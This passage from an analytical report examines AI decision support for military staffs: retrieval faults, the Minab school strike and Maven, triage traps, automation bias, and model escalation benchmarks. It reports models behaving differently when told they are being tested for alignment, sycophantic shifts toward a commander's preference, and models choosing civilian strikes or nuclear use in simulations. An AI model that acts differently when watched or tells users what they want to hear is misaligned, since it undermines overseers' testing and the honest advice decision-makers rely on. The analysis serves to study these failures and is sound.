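5. When an analyst asks a question, the software turns the question into numbers too. It compares the question's list *q* with each chunk's list *d* by calculating (*q* · *d*) / (|*q*| |*d*|), the cosine of the angle between them, and takes the 20 chunks with the highest values.
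6. A slower and more precise model processes the question together with each of the 20 chunks and scores how well they match. The software drops any chunk that scores below 0.1 and keeps at most five.
7. The language model receives those five passages with an instruction to stick to them and name its sources. It also receives up to 15 rules drawn from users' earlier complaints, up to 100 earlier turns of the conversation, and the question.

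Dantas and colleagues set the limit of five passages because language models tend to overlook material in the middle of a long prompt. But if the passage that matters comes sixth, the model writes its answer without it. The scores in steps 5 and 6 measure only whether a passage is about the question, and the index has no field for whether the passage is still in force or whom it binds.

### What the Brazilian pilot measured

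Dantas and colleagues gave four Air Force image analysts a ten-question multiple-choice test on electromagnetic waves and antennas, the basics behind the manual. The analysts could consult the manual but had no AI. The system, running on a laptop, then answered the same questions.

| Who answered | Correct out of 10 | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst 1 | 10 | 26 |
| Analyst 2 | 10 | 42 |
| Analyst 3 | 10 | 23 |
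| Analyst 4 | 8 | 15 |
| System, giving only the letter of the answer | 8 | 7.1 |
| System, adding a short justification | 8 | 20.3 |

According to the abstract, the system matched the human score of 8 out of 10, but only one of the four analysts scored 8. The other three scored 10, so the average was 9.5.

The system's speed also depends on whether it has to justify its answers. It took 7.1 minutes, against a human average of 26.5, when the prompt asked only for a single letter as the answer, which gives an officer no reasoning to check. When the prompt also asked for two to four lines of justification, which Dantas and colleagues consider essential for auditing, the same model took 20.3 minutes. The fourth analyst got the same score in 15 minutes. Much of the delay arose because the laptop's graphics card was too small for the model, so better hardware would reduce it.

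Ten questions are too few to establish how accurate the system is. A system that answers only 44 per cent of such questions correctly would still get eight or more out of ten right about one time in forty. A score of eight is therefore compatible with a true accuracy of roughly 44 to 97 per cent. For the analysts, a perfect ten is compatible with a true accuracy as low as 69 per cent.

The researchers also tried a smaller model, which got five questions right when it had to justify its answers and seven when it didn't. They suspect that an early mistake in the written reasoning biases the final answer. The gap is only two questions, and they also changed the randomness setting between the two runs, so this is weak evidence at most. If the effect is real, asking for the written reasons that let an officer check an answer would also make the answer less likely to be right.

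In the other half of the pilot, the analysts wrote a target report by hand and rated its mental demand at 6.0 out of 7 on average. Dantas and colleagues infer that a tool which finds the right pages could reduce that demand. This is plausible, but no analyst has yet worked with the tool, and the researchers plan to compare working with it and by hand next. The test also used only one manual, whereas a headquarters works from many documents that partly disagree. The pilot does not show how the system would handle them.

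### Faults that a working search leaves in place

A search that works as designed can still give a commander the wrong rule, most simply by returning a superseded document. The Brazilian system finds duplicates by comparing a digital fingerprint of each chunk, which catches only exact copies. If a new edition changes "ten days" to "seven days", the two versions of the paragraph have different fingerprints, so both can stay in the index and rank almost equally. When someone uploads a new version, the system clears its temporary memory of recent searches. Dantas and colleagues say this guarantees that analysts get the latest guidance, but it only forces a fresh search, which can still find the old edition unless somebody has removed it.

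The tool can also rank advice above a binding order. Suppose the convoy planners ask it which road to take and how to plan the route, and it scores the passages as follows. The scores are invented.

| Place | Passage | Score | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Convoy manual, choosing a route | 0.91 | Advice |
| 2 | Convoy manual, scouting a route | 0.88 | Advice |
| 3 | Convoy manual, previous edition, choosing a route | 0.87 | Superseded |
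| 4 | Convoy manual, alternative routes | 0.83 | Advice |
| 5 | Summary of sixty earlier convoys | 0.79 | Evidence |
| 6 | Theatre order, uninspected bridges | 0.74 | Binding |
| 7 | Theatre order, who may grant an exception | 0.52 | Binding |

The theatre order comes sixth because it is about bridges, engineers and inspection dates and hardly mentions routes. The model receives only the first five passages, and the old edition of the manual takes one of those places, so the order is left out. The model recommends the coast road, with a scouting party ahead and an alternative ready. Every sentence of that answer has a genuine source, but following it would send 600 people across a bridge that the order forbids them to use.

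Raising the limit from five passages to seven would fix this case, but in another the order might come ninth. Searching the binding texts separately and reserving places for them is safer. If only a few orders are in force, the software can give the model all of them with every question.

The last passage in the table shows how an exception can be separated from its rule. The 128-token overlap guarantees only that a passage of about that length, perhaps ninety English words, stays in one chunk. If the rule about bridges and the power to grant exceptions are further apart than that, they can end up in different chunks, which are ranked separately, so planners may receive one without the other. They may then give up the coast road without learning whom they could ask for an exception, or mistake the exception for a general permission. Models that accept a whole manual at once avoid splitting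 the text this way, though somebody still has to specify which edition is in force.

Citations help an officer find the source, but they don't prove that the source supports the claim. A model that writes its own references can cite a page that doesn't exist or a real page that doesn't contain the claim. Software can prevent invented page numbers by copying each reference from the index. Checking that the page supports the claim is harder, and Dantas and colleagues list automatic checks of this as future work. Until such checks are reliable, someone has to read the cited page to check the claim.

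The Brazilian system also learns from complaints. When a user marks an answer as bad and adds a comment, it adds the comment to later prompts as a rule. In testing, a reviewer asked for numbered lists and got them within two more turns. But the software would accept a comment about content in the same way. Suppose a tired planner writes "Stop mentioning bridge inspections, we know". If the staff share one set of rules, the tool may leave inspections out for the next shift's officer, who doesn't know about them, even though nobody with authority has approved the rule.

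### How doctrine writers review AI text

*Army doctrine writers embrace AI to speed knowledge to the force* (Stenson, 2026) describes a case at the Combined Arms Doctrine Directorate in Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, where staff write US Army doctrine. An AI tool based a question for a doctrine test on an outdated manual, and the user caught the mistake only because they were an expert on the topic.

The directorate's writers use AI to search hundreds of texts for historical examples, check grammar and get started on difficult passages. Once, a tool produced three paragraphs and the writers kept one sentence. Every writer gets basic training, and the directorate plans for each division to have one person with deeper expertise who helps the rest. The director, Richard Creed, sets the rule for checking: "Humans will review every line of what an LLM produces for accuracy." He adds that this works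 only if the reviewers know their subject.

That is a sound rule for text that will become doctrine, because other headquarters will load it into their own tools, which would then repeat any error as official doctrine. There is little evidence of how well the rule works. Stenson writes for an Army public affairs office and doesn't count the errors that reviewers caught or missed.

The rule is harder to apply in a headquarters. Doctrine writers work over months or years, while the convoy planners have six hours and can check only the most important lines against their sources. Checking each line also doesn't show what has been left out. An officer could open every citation in the coast road recommendation, find no mistake, and still not notice that the theatre order is missing. Only the separate list of orders in force would reveal that.

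### What records of past operations leave out

A record of past operations can mislead even when every entry is accurate, because of what it leaves out. All sixty convoys in the example took either the coast road or the hill road. If a planner asks about the valley road, the tool may correctly report that it has no record of a roadblock there, but this is not evidence that the road is safe, because no recorded convoy used it. Such records may also omit trips that staff planned and then cancelled, along with the reasons for cancelling, which could be the most useful information for a planner.

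Survivor bias arises when only the cases that came through leave a record. Abraham Wald, a statistician who worked for the US military in the Second World War, had to estimate the vulnerability of aircraft from the damage on those that returned, although the worst-hit aircraft had not come back. Convoy reports could have the same defect. The recorded roadblock rates were 6 per cent on the coast road (three in 48 trips) and 17 per cent on the hill road. Suppose convoys file a report only if they arrive, and *m* further convoys met a roadblock on the coast road and turned back. The true rate is then

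(3 + *m*) / (48 + *m*)

With *m* = 6 this is 9 in 54, also about 17 per cent, so six missing reports would wipe out the coast road's advantage. The staff can look for missing reports by comparing the convoy reports with a departure log, such as the one at the gate or the fuel point.

Conditions also change, even without an enemy who adapts. Most of the recorded coast road trips took place in the dry season, when the dam was sound. AI systems that learn from past data have the same problem. According to Air Force Times, an experimental US Air Force targeting system was right about 25 per cent of the time in real conditions in 2021, while reporting 90 per cent confidence. The general who described the result blamed the training data. The same article cites Pentagon figures, published in 2024, showing that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per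 cent for human analysts, and that its accuracy fell below 30 per cent in conditions such as bad weather. Current versions may do better, but the Air Force case shows why a planner should not read a confidence score as a measure of accuracy under new conditions.

A figure from the records should therefore appear with its circumstances. "Three roadblocks in 48 coast road trips, mostly in the dry season, counting only convoys that arrived" is a line longer than "Coast road, 6 per cent", but it lets the commander judge how much the figure applies to tonight.

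### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, US missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Airwars (2026), which documents civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead. In mid-October, Pentagon officials were planning to withhold their investigation report until after the November elections at the earliest, so most of what follows comes from officials who spoke anonymously to American news organisations.

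The school stood on land that had once belonged to a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite images from 2016 show a fence between the school and the compound, and a separate entrance, according to SAN's *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. By 2018 the images showed painted walls and a football pitch. The school had its own website. Yet the main US target database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. In March The New York Times (2026) reported that officers at Central Command had created the target coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency.

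The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that an analyst recorded the change in 2019, but in a digital tool with no link to the target database. Others reviewed the building several times in later years, but nobody updated the database. It dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

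The analyst's note did not reach the commanders, but a more general warning did. Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that databases carried warnings that intelligence about potential targets in Iran was badly out of date. Senior commanders bypassed the warnings and approved strikes, including the one that hit the school. Two of Cohen's sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war.

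Target vetting, a further but optional check, tests whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. One former senior intelligence official found it unthinkable that a commander would skip vetting on the first day of a campaign, but The Decoder says it is unclear whether anyone started it. Officials cited in Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* said that no one from the Pentagon's civilian harm teams, which had been deeply cut, reviewed the site before the attack.

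The role of AI is more disputed. In March, officials thought new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Bloomberg later reported that Pentagon investigators had found over-reliance on AI among the contributing causes, along with flawed intelligence and old imagery. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* says that Bloomberg spoke to more than two dozen current and former officials, some of whom said Central Command personnel expected Maven to point out old or contradictory intelligence. Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". If both accounts are right, the staff relied on the software for a check that its maker had not agreed to provide. Maven had also cut much of the work on target lists from hours to minutes, which left less time for someone to notice a problem.

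These accounts are not fully consistent. If the databases carried warnings, it is odd that staff were waiting for Maven to raise them. Some sources may be describing staff officers who assumed that no alert meant no problem, and others senior commanders who saw an alert and went ahead. Only the full investigation could settle this.

Nobody has shown that an AI system nominated the school as a target. Klare wrote in May that the site had been on an AI-generated target list, but in the same paragraph he called AI's role in the strike unclear. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* reports no evidence that Maven malfunctioned or chose the target on its own. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that former officials were still saying in late November that the AI systems had largely performed as programmed. Their account is compatible with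 the finding about over-reliance, because software can correctly process a false record that people have stopped checking.

Maven's targeting functions are very different from a search of convoy doctrine, but neither could use information held in a disconnected store. No ranking method could have found the analyst's note in a system that the search did not reach. Better use of software might still have helped. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* notes that comparing current satellite images with older ones would have given reviewers reason to doubt the record, and that it is unclear whether anyone asked for a comparison. After the strike, Palantir gave Maven a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target. An anonymous source told Bloomberg that the function had already found some anomalies.

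Cohen's sources say that Central Command restricted access to its interviews about the strike, although the interviews could have helped commanders who were still ordering attacks. The Defense Intelligence Agency's usual in-depth review had not begun by early July. A US official said the separate investigation had replaced it. For anyone who maintains a document store, a fault in one record is reason to check similar records at once, without waiting to find out who was to blame.

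### A checklist for the document store

A headquarters with thousands of documents cannot prepare them all to the same standard. It should start with the orders in force, because they are comparatively few and the most dangerous to miss, then prepare the doctrine for its likely missions, and leave old records until last.

1. Give every document an owner and an expiry date. The owner is a named post, such as the operations officer, whose holder must confirm that the text is current. When the date passes, a manual or a record leaves the search. An order stays, because it may still bind, but the tool withholds any recommendation that depends on it until the owner has called the issuing headquarters. A warning label alone is too weak, since commanders in the Iran war could approve strikes in spite of one.

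2. Remove the old edition on the day the new one goes in. This includes any descriptions of its diagrams that software wrote. If the staff need the old text for reference, they can keep it in an archive that the tool does not search.

3. Write down the order of precedence and store it with each passage. Law comes first, then policy, orders and rules of engagement, with the higher headquarters prevailing unless it has allowed an exception. Doctrine comes next and records last. The software should search the binding texts separately, so that they never compete with a manual for a place.

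4. Display conflicts. If one order closes uninspected bridges after seven days and another after ten, the tool should put the two passages side by side with their dates and issuing headquarters. It should not blend them or choose between them. The operations officer or the legal adviser resolves the conflict and records the decision.

5. Keep rules and exceptions together. Each passage on the screen should open the whole section that it came from, with any paragraph that it refers to.

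6. Allow "no guidance found" as an answer. A cut-off like the Brazilian system's 0.1 removes only the weakest matches, and a model that receives a loosely related passage may build an answer on it. The staff can try a question that they know the store cannot answer. The reply should also list which collections the tool searched, because guidance may exist elsewhere and silence is not permission.

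7. Have someone approve what the tool learns from its users. A request for numbered lists can take effect at once. A comment that changes which rules or risks appear should go to the owner of the document concerned.

8. Give people a way to report a wrong record, and make sure that the report reaches the store the tool uses. In July a letter to the defence secretary, published by Senator Kaine's office (2026), asked what formal procedures exist for analysts to raise concerns about a target and for others to review it afterwards. A headquarters should be able to answer the same questions about its own documents. Until the owner has dealt with a report, the tool should show it beside the disputed passage.

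9. Attach the count, the dates, the conditions and the known gaps to every historical figure. For the valley road, the entry would read "no recorded convoys", and the tool should leave its roadblock rate blank.

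## How summaries and ranked options shape the choice

The tool can narrow the choice before the commander sees it, even when the staff have prepared the document store well. Suppose they correctly left the valley road's roadblock rate blank because no recorded convoy has used that road. If the tool's ranking formula needs a number for every criterion, the tool will drop the valley road, and the brief will compare two roads instead of three.

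An essay published by E-International Relations (2022) explains that software affects a decision even when a person makes the final choice, because the decision is the output of a process that includes the software. Army planners already fix part of this process in advance. They mark decision points, which are moments when they expect the commander to have to choose, and list the responses in a decision support matrix, which is essentially a spreadsheet.

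### Order, wording and confidence figures

A ranking can depend on a number that the commander never sees. Suppose the tool gives the coast road 9 out of 10 for speed and 3 for the condition of the road and its bridge, and gives the hill road 4 and 9. If speed has a weight of *w* and condition has the rest, the totals are

coast = 9*w* + 3(1 − *w*) = 3 + 6*w*

hill = 4*w* + 9(1 − *w*) = 9 − 5*w*

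The coast road ranks first whenever *w* is above 6/11 (about 0.55). At a weight of 0.5, the hill road leads 6.5 to 6.0, and at 0.6, the coast road leads 6.6 to 6.0. The commander should judge how much speed counts against a doubtful bridge. If a developer set *w* at 0.6 last year, the developer has already made that judgement, and nobody can tell this from a list with the coast road at the top.

Wording can have a similar effect. A summary can accurately report three roadblocks in 48 trips as "94 per cent of convoys met no roadblock" or as "one convoy in sixteen met a roadblock". Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in 1981 that people may choose differently depending on whether the same facts are presented as gains or losses. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) treats this framing effect as a fundamental problem for decision support systems of any kind.

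Confidence scores make a ranking look more precise. A road scored 0.86 ranks above one scored 0.84 even if the scoring method cannot distinguish between them. The scores can also be very inaccurate, as the Air Force's experimental targeting system showed.

### The triage trap

Leaving an option out is harder to correct than any of these, because nothing on the page looks wrong. Talbert (2026), a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist who supports Special Operations Command, names this problem in *The Triage Trap*, an article for War on the Rocks. In a triage trap, an AI-enabled workflow determines which options reach the commander before the commander weighs any of them.

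Talbert insists that a triage trap differs from automation bias. A commander with automation bias sees several plausible targets and picks the wrong one because the system recommended it. In a triage trap, the system has already filtered out the other targets, so the commander can only approve or reject the one it shows.

The difference affects which remedy will work. Suppose the best option has an 80 per cent chance of surviving the filter, and the commander has a 90 per cent chance of picking it if it is shown. The chance of ending up with the best option is then 0.8 × 0.9, or 72 per cent. Training that made the commander's judgement perfect would raise this only to 80 per cent, because scepticism about the options shown cannot restore a missing one. Talbert therefore wants doctrine to state when a system must show competing hypotheses, alternative targets or its own uncertainty, even if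 this takes longer.

Talbert's examples support the distinction unevenly. In 2003, American Patriot missile crews trusted automated threat classifications over contrary human observations, which contributed to two friendly aircraft being shot down. Talbert concedes that the crews could see the conflicting evidence, so they failed to weigh it. He also cites contested reports about Israeli targeting, in which alternatives either never reached the reviewer or were only nominally available. The second possibility blurs his distinction, because an alternative on the fourth page of a list that nobody has time to open is technically visible, but the commander will not consider it.

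His best example comes from a training exercise in which he played on the enemy side. His team's AI system was monitoring surveillance video from a hotel. When a role-player from the other team left by a side exit in a simple disguise with his head down, the system lowered that camera's priority. After another sensor suggested the man had gone, an analyst rewound the footage by hand and recognised his uneven walk. The analyst could correct the mistake because the system had ranked the footage lower rather than deleting it.

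### Human staffs filter too

A commander without AI doesn't see every option either, because planners bring perhaps three courses of action out of the dozens they could have developed. Talbert accepts that this filtering is older than AI. If software filters no worse than a tired staff, it is fair to ask why it should worry the commander more.

One reason is scale. A planner who rejected four routes can probably name them an hour later, but software that screened ten thousand buildings has rejected far more than anyone could review. One badly chosen threshold affects all of them.

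Another reason is the risk of shared blind spots, which Brittain-Hale and Soldaat raised. If every combatant command uses the same system, one rule in it could remove the same kind of option for all of them. For language models, the evidence supports only a weaker version of this worry. Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, gave six models the same briefings and menus of actions that groups of American students had received in four crisis simulations. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the models scored 0.41 among themselves and 0.39 with the students' choices included, a very small difference. The models also agreed less with each other in the second round.

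A model often gives different answers when the same options are listed in a different order. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a study by CSIS and the company Scale AI, put each of 9,514 prompts to eight models five times, changing only the order of the options. On questions about escalation in a crisis, all five answers matched for 43 per cent of the prompts. Two headquarters using the same model could therefore receive different recommendations on the same question. They would still share the model's overall leaning, such as how readily it recommends a threat. A shared leaning is harder to notice than a shared answer because it appears only across many cases.

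The last difference is whether anyone can question the filter, as a commander can question an officer. A language model can also produce an explanation, but *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) cites earlier work in which models' explanations left out the cue that had changed their answers. Officers also forget and rationalise. Ordinary ranking software could give a better account than either by logging every option it removed and the rule that removed it. Whether an AI filter is easier or harder to question than a human one therefore depends largely on whether it keeps such a log.

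### What the models themselves lean towards

In 2024 Rivera and colleagues had language models play rival states in simulated crises. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that peaceful actions were more common than escalation, but that most of the models occasionally jumped to extreme violence. Also in 2024, Lamparth and colleagues found that models were more aggressive than national security experts in a US–China wargame. Those models are now obsolete, but later researchers have reused the methods.

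Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, adapted Rivera's simulation to test which targets models choose. In each simulation, one model played six anonymous states for 14 turns. On every turn, each state took three actions from a list of 30. The list included five strikes on military targets, five on dual-use targets such as power stations, and five on civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps. Drinkall ran 30 simulations with each of three models, ten in each of three regions.

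| Model | Civilian strikes per simulation | Simulations with at least one | Dual-use strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | 3.47 | About two-thirds | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | 1.50 | About one-third | 16.83 |
| Gemini-2.5 | 0.90 | About one-sixth | 14.77 |

Every model chose some strikes that would break the rule against attacking civilians. Drinkall's estimate of civilian deaths per dual-use or civilian strike, based on past conflicts, rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. Region made no significant difference to the number of civilian strikes, though two of the models hit more dual-use targets in some regions than in the South China Sea.

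These figures are easy to overinterpret. Half the actions on the list were strikes, which Drinkall thinks may have encouraged aggression. Six states each took three actions per turn for 14 turns, a total of 252, so random choices would have produced about 42 civilian strikes, far more than any model chose. Drinkall had no human players for comparison, and all three models are old. The finding most likely to last is that models differ, so a headquarters that switches models may also change how much legal risk its options carry.

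Newer models still miss legal limits. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 136 scenarios from real conflicts since 1945. Claude Opus 4.6 complied with the applicable legal constraint in 92 per cent of cases, and Llama-3.2-3B, a small model that can run on a laptop, in 31 per cent. Compressing the small model to save memory cut its score to 7.5 per cent, which should concern any unit planning to work without a network. Models that identified more of the constraints also complied more often, so many violations probably began with a failure to identify the rule. Three of the tested models also judged the results, using checklists written by legal experts, so the exact scores are somewhat uncertain.

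Refusals can also remove options, though a refusal is at least visible. In the same test, the commercial models refused scenarios linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, but no model refused similarly violent scenarios from the post-Soviet region.

How readily models choose force in studies depends heavily on the role researchers give them. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play opposing leaders in 21 nuclear crisis games. Each model used tactical nuclear weapons in at least 64 per cent of its games, and none chose any of the eight available concessions, even when losing. Jensen and colleagues instead asked models to recommend one of five actions to a state. Each model recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2 per cent of its answers and nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent. A staff tool is closer to the adviser in the second study,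 but neither study reproduced a headquarters or compared the models with people.

The wording of the request matters too. In Payne's games, GPT-5.2's median peak escalation was 175 without a deadline and 900 with one, on a scale where 450 means tactical nuclear use and 1,000 means all-out nuclear war. The scenarios also differed, so the deadline may not explain the whole increase, but nearly every military request has a deadline. In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), priming eight models for coercion made all of them more escalatory in a simulated dispute over Greenland. GPT-5.4's score rose from 0.066 to 0.135, while Claude Opus 4.7's rose only from 0.061 to 0.077. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) posed one nuclear decision to nine models in different languages, and Jensen and colleagues report that some recommended a strike far less often in Japanese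 than in English.

A model's answers also depend on which state it is advising. Jensen and colleagues found that models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. They warn against calling this bias, because states have different nuclear policies, so good advice may differ between them.

Chupilkin asked 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, how willing they were to start a war in each of 32 situations. In half the requests he added the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values", and average willingness fell from 20.7 to 7.3 out of 100. Without the sentence, the chance of success was the strongest influence on 17 of the 20 models. With it, civilian casualties were the strongest influence on 12, mainly because the models gave less weight to success and public support.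 There was no clear general rise in the weight they gave to civilian casualties. A headquarters that tells a tool it is being tested may therefore approve one that ranks options differently in normal use. Test prompts should look like the staff's normal requests.

### When the model knows what the commander wants

Sycophancy could shift a recommendation towards the commander's known preference without anyone intending it. The likely cause is training, because developers reward answers that people rate highly, and people often like to hear that they are right. Chupilkin cites earlier research in which models adjusted their answers to users' beliefs. His own experiment shows how much a single sentence of context can change, but it didn't test sycophancy because the added sentence named no preferred answer.

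This is a practical problem because the commander states an intent before any options exist, and the staff will naturally paste it into the tool. The tool needs an intent such as "get all 600 people out, including the patients", but not the commander's preference for the coast road.

When the tool's input reveals the commander's preference, a recommendation that matches it is much weaker evidence that the preferred option is best. Suppose that without this information the tool recommends the coast road 80 per cent of the time when that road is best and 30 per cent of the time when it isn't. For a commander who began at even odds, the recommendation raises the probability that the coast road is best to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.3), or 73 per cent. If including the commander's preference for the coast road raises those two rates to 95 and 80 per cent, the recommendation raises the probability only to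 54 per cent. The commander is still likely to feel more confident because the recommendation matches that preference.

The staff can check for this in a few minutes by asking the tool the same question with no stated preference, with the commander favouring the coast road, and with the commander favouring the hill road. They should run each version at least five times, because a difference between two single answers may be the ordinary inconsistency that Jensen and colleagues measured. If the road ranked first changes to match the stated preference, the staff should leave preferences out of their requests and disregard any earlier agreement between the tool and the commander.

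### Four ways to present the output

A headquarters can ask for one recommendation, a ranked list, an unranked list with the case against each option, or evidence without a recommendation. Giving the commander more choice usually takes more time. In the convoy example, a single recommendation took 170 minutes to understand, check and change, so it had to arrive by 15:10. Suppose each of the two other roads adds 15 minutes if the brief only ranks it, or 30 minutes if the brief also sets out the case against it. Suppose too that the staff need two hours to build options from the evidence alone.

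| Format | Minutes needed | Latest arrival for a decision at 18:00 | What the commander may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One recommendation | 170 | 15:10 | Every alternative |
| Ranked options | 200 | 14:40 | The weights behind the order |
| Unranked options, with the case against each | 230 | 14:10 | Options that nobody put on the list |
| Evidence without a recommendation | 350 | 12:10 | Evidence that the tool did not select |

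There is little evidence for choosing between these formats. No human decision-maker read the output in the model tests above, so those tests can reveal faults in the output but not which format leads to better choices.

A single recommendation suits decisions that must be made in seconds, such as missile defence, where Talbert accepts that machines may need to act first. For slower decisions, its weakness is that the tool's answers vary between runs. If the tool recommends the hill road once, the commander can't tell whether it would do so again. Running the request five times and reporting "hill road in three of five runs" is an easy improvement.

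A commander needs to see the weights behind a ranked list as well as the alternatives. One added line, such as "the coast road comes first if speed counts for more than 55 per cent", would let the commander judge how much speed should count. Talbert would also hide confidence scores until the reader has recorded a first judgement, so that the number doesn't anchor it. He wants questioning an option to take no more clicks than approving it, and he wants the decision-maker to give a one-sentence reason before authorising a strike. He admits that these steps take time and could become formalities, and he reports no trial of them.

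An unranked list of options with objections makes it harder for a commander to approve the first option and move on. One option still has to come first, so the software should shuffle the order. Shuffling also helps when a model chooses. In two-option questions about arms control, Llama picked the second option 65 per cent of the time, whichever option that was, which was the strongest order bias that Jensen and colleagues found.

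Any fixed list of options can also leave out a sensible compromise. Jensen and colleagues reran a sample of their questions with "None of the above" as an extra choice. On arms control, models chose it in 14 of 24 answers, and all 14 proposed cooperating on certain conditions, which the original list did not allow. Across all the topics, the original lists left out less than this suggests, since at least one reviewer matched 28 of the 40 alternatives to the model's usual answer. For the convoy, the missing compromise might be to split it and send the patients by a different road.

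A tool that presents evidence without a recommendation leaves the most for people to decide. The brigade at Fort Polk worked roughly this way when its planners built their options by hand. But the convoy staff would need the evidence by 12:10, ten minutes after the order arrived, and the tool would still have selected what they read.

If the output arrives by 14:10, the unranked list with objections is the best choice for the convoy, because the decision involves weighing the patients' safety against other risks and the buses can't easily turn back. If it arrives later, the staff can use a single recommendation and add the options the tool discarded.

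### The convoy brief in two versions

In the first version, the tool has dropped the valley road without mentioning it.

> **Recommendation: hill road.** The coast road takes two and a half hours, but its bridge is two days past the inspection limit. The theatre order closes the road unless engineers inspect the bridge or theatre headquarters grants an exception. The hill road is open and takes five hours. Convoys met roadblocks on 2 of 12 recorded trips. Forty hospital patients may not survive the longer journey.

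Every sentence in the first version is true, but a commander who reads it will think the choice is between risking the patients on the hill road and trying to get the coast road opened. The second version adds one paragraph to the same text.

> **The valley road was discarded.** It has no recorded convoys, so the tool could not calculate a roadblock rate and did not score the route. The journey takes three hours. Engineers inspected the bridge three days ago. The first eight kilometres lie in the flood path if the dam fails. Reconsidering the route requires a threat estimate from the intelligence officer, which takes about 30 minutes.

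The addition takes about twenty seconds to read. The commander can see that the tool rejected the road because a number was missing, which is no evidence of how dangerous the road is. The flood path may still be a good reason to reject it. But the commander might decide that a short time below the dam is a smaller risk to the patients than two extra hours in the hills, and ask for the threat estimate.

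A targeting system can't list thousands of discarded buildings this way, but it can group them by the rule that excluded them and let an officer open a sample from each group. One group might be labelled "412 sites removed because the newest image was more than a year old". Neither kind of list can include options the tool never generated, such as the split convoy. To catch those, the planners should spend ten minutes writing down their own options before they open the tool's.

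## When people follow wrong advice and reject right advice

A brief can show the commander all three roads, with the case against each, and still give the wrong inspection date for a bridge, which somebody then has to doubt. Experiments on soldiers and cadets have mostly found less deference to AI than writers on military AI often assume, and sometimes none. But people who solved puzzles with an AI's help adopted many of its mistakes. The experiments measured different things, and some resemble reading an AI summary of doctrine much more than others do.

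### Why people stop checking

Automation bias begins with the cost of a check. To confirm that a bridge is within its inspection limit, an officer on the convoy staff has to find the paragraph in the theatre order and reach the engineers, which takes about an hour. If *e* is the chance that the tool's statement is wrong, *L* the loss if nobody notices, and *c* the cost of the check, then the check is worth making when

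*e* × *L* > *c*

If the tool is wrong one time in ten, an hour spent checking is worthwhile if a missed error would waste more than ten hours of work. If it is wrong one time in a hundred, the error has to waste more than a hundred hours. So it makes sense to check a good tool less often, and this becomes automation bias only when people check less than the stakes and the tool's record justify. An officer who has stopped checking the tool's memos, where a mistake wastes ten minutes, may out of habit also skip checking its advice about a bridge that 600 people are about to cross.

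The tool's record also tends to look better than it is. Suppose 10 of its last 100 summaries contained an error, and the staff checked 20 and found about two errors. If they count the 80 unchecked summaries as correct, they will put the error rate at 2 per cent rather than 10, and next month they will probably check fewer. Even a fully checked record can mislead, because 50 correct summaries in a row are compatible with a true error rate of almost 6 per cent.

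Research on other kinds of automation supports this account. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) quote a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, who found that people made significantly more errors of automation bias with automation that was "constantly highly accurate" than with automation whose accuracy varied. Kahn and her co-authors conclude that higher accuracy makes automation bias more likely. The review's comparison is a little narrower, because people using a system whose accuracy varies are also reminded regularly that it can fail, and those reminders may matter as much as the system's average accuracy.

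A more accurate tool can still be safer overall when staff check it less carefully. Suppose one tool is wrong in 10 per cent of its summaries and the staff catch half of the errors. Then 5 errors in every 100 summaries reach the commander. Suppose a better tool is wrong in only 2 per cent, but the staff check it less carefully and catch only a fifth of the errors. Then 1.6 errors in every 100 summaries reach the commander. The total is lower, but each error the better tool makes, including one about a bridge, is more likely to go uncaught.

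The precision of a language model's text is also a misleading cue. When a staff officer gives the exact date of an inspection, he has probably looked it up, so a commander can reasonably take precision as a sign of checking. A language model can produce an exact date as easily without a source as with one. A commander who interprets its precision in the same way will trust the text too much. This part of the explanation is plausible, but it is an inference from how people judge each other's work.

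In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, published in an Australian Army journal, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues review two further reasons given by those who fear over-reliance. The first is that people are what psychologists have called "cognitive misers", who take shortcuts to save mental effort, and accepting a ready-made answer saves a lot of it. The second, known in the literature as moral buffering, is that deferring to a machine can protect someone emotionally if the decision ends in disaster, because the machine seems to share the guilt. Moral buffering would affect even an officer with plenty of time.

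### Why people dismiss good advice

Algorithm aversion has its own causes, so it isn't simply the reverse of automation bias. One cause is seeing a system fail. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, cite research in which distrust grew after a failure, even if the system was normally very reliable. If so, a planner who finds a made-up unit name in the tool's output in the morning may ignore its correct warning about a bridge in the afternoon.

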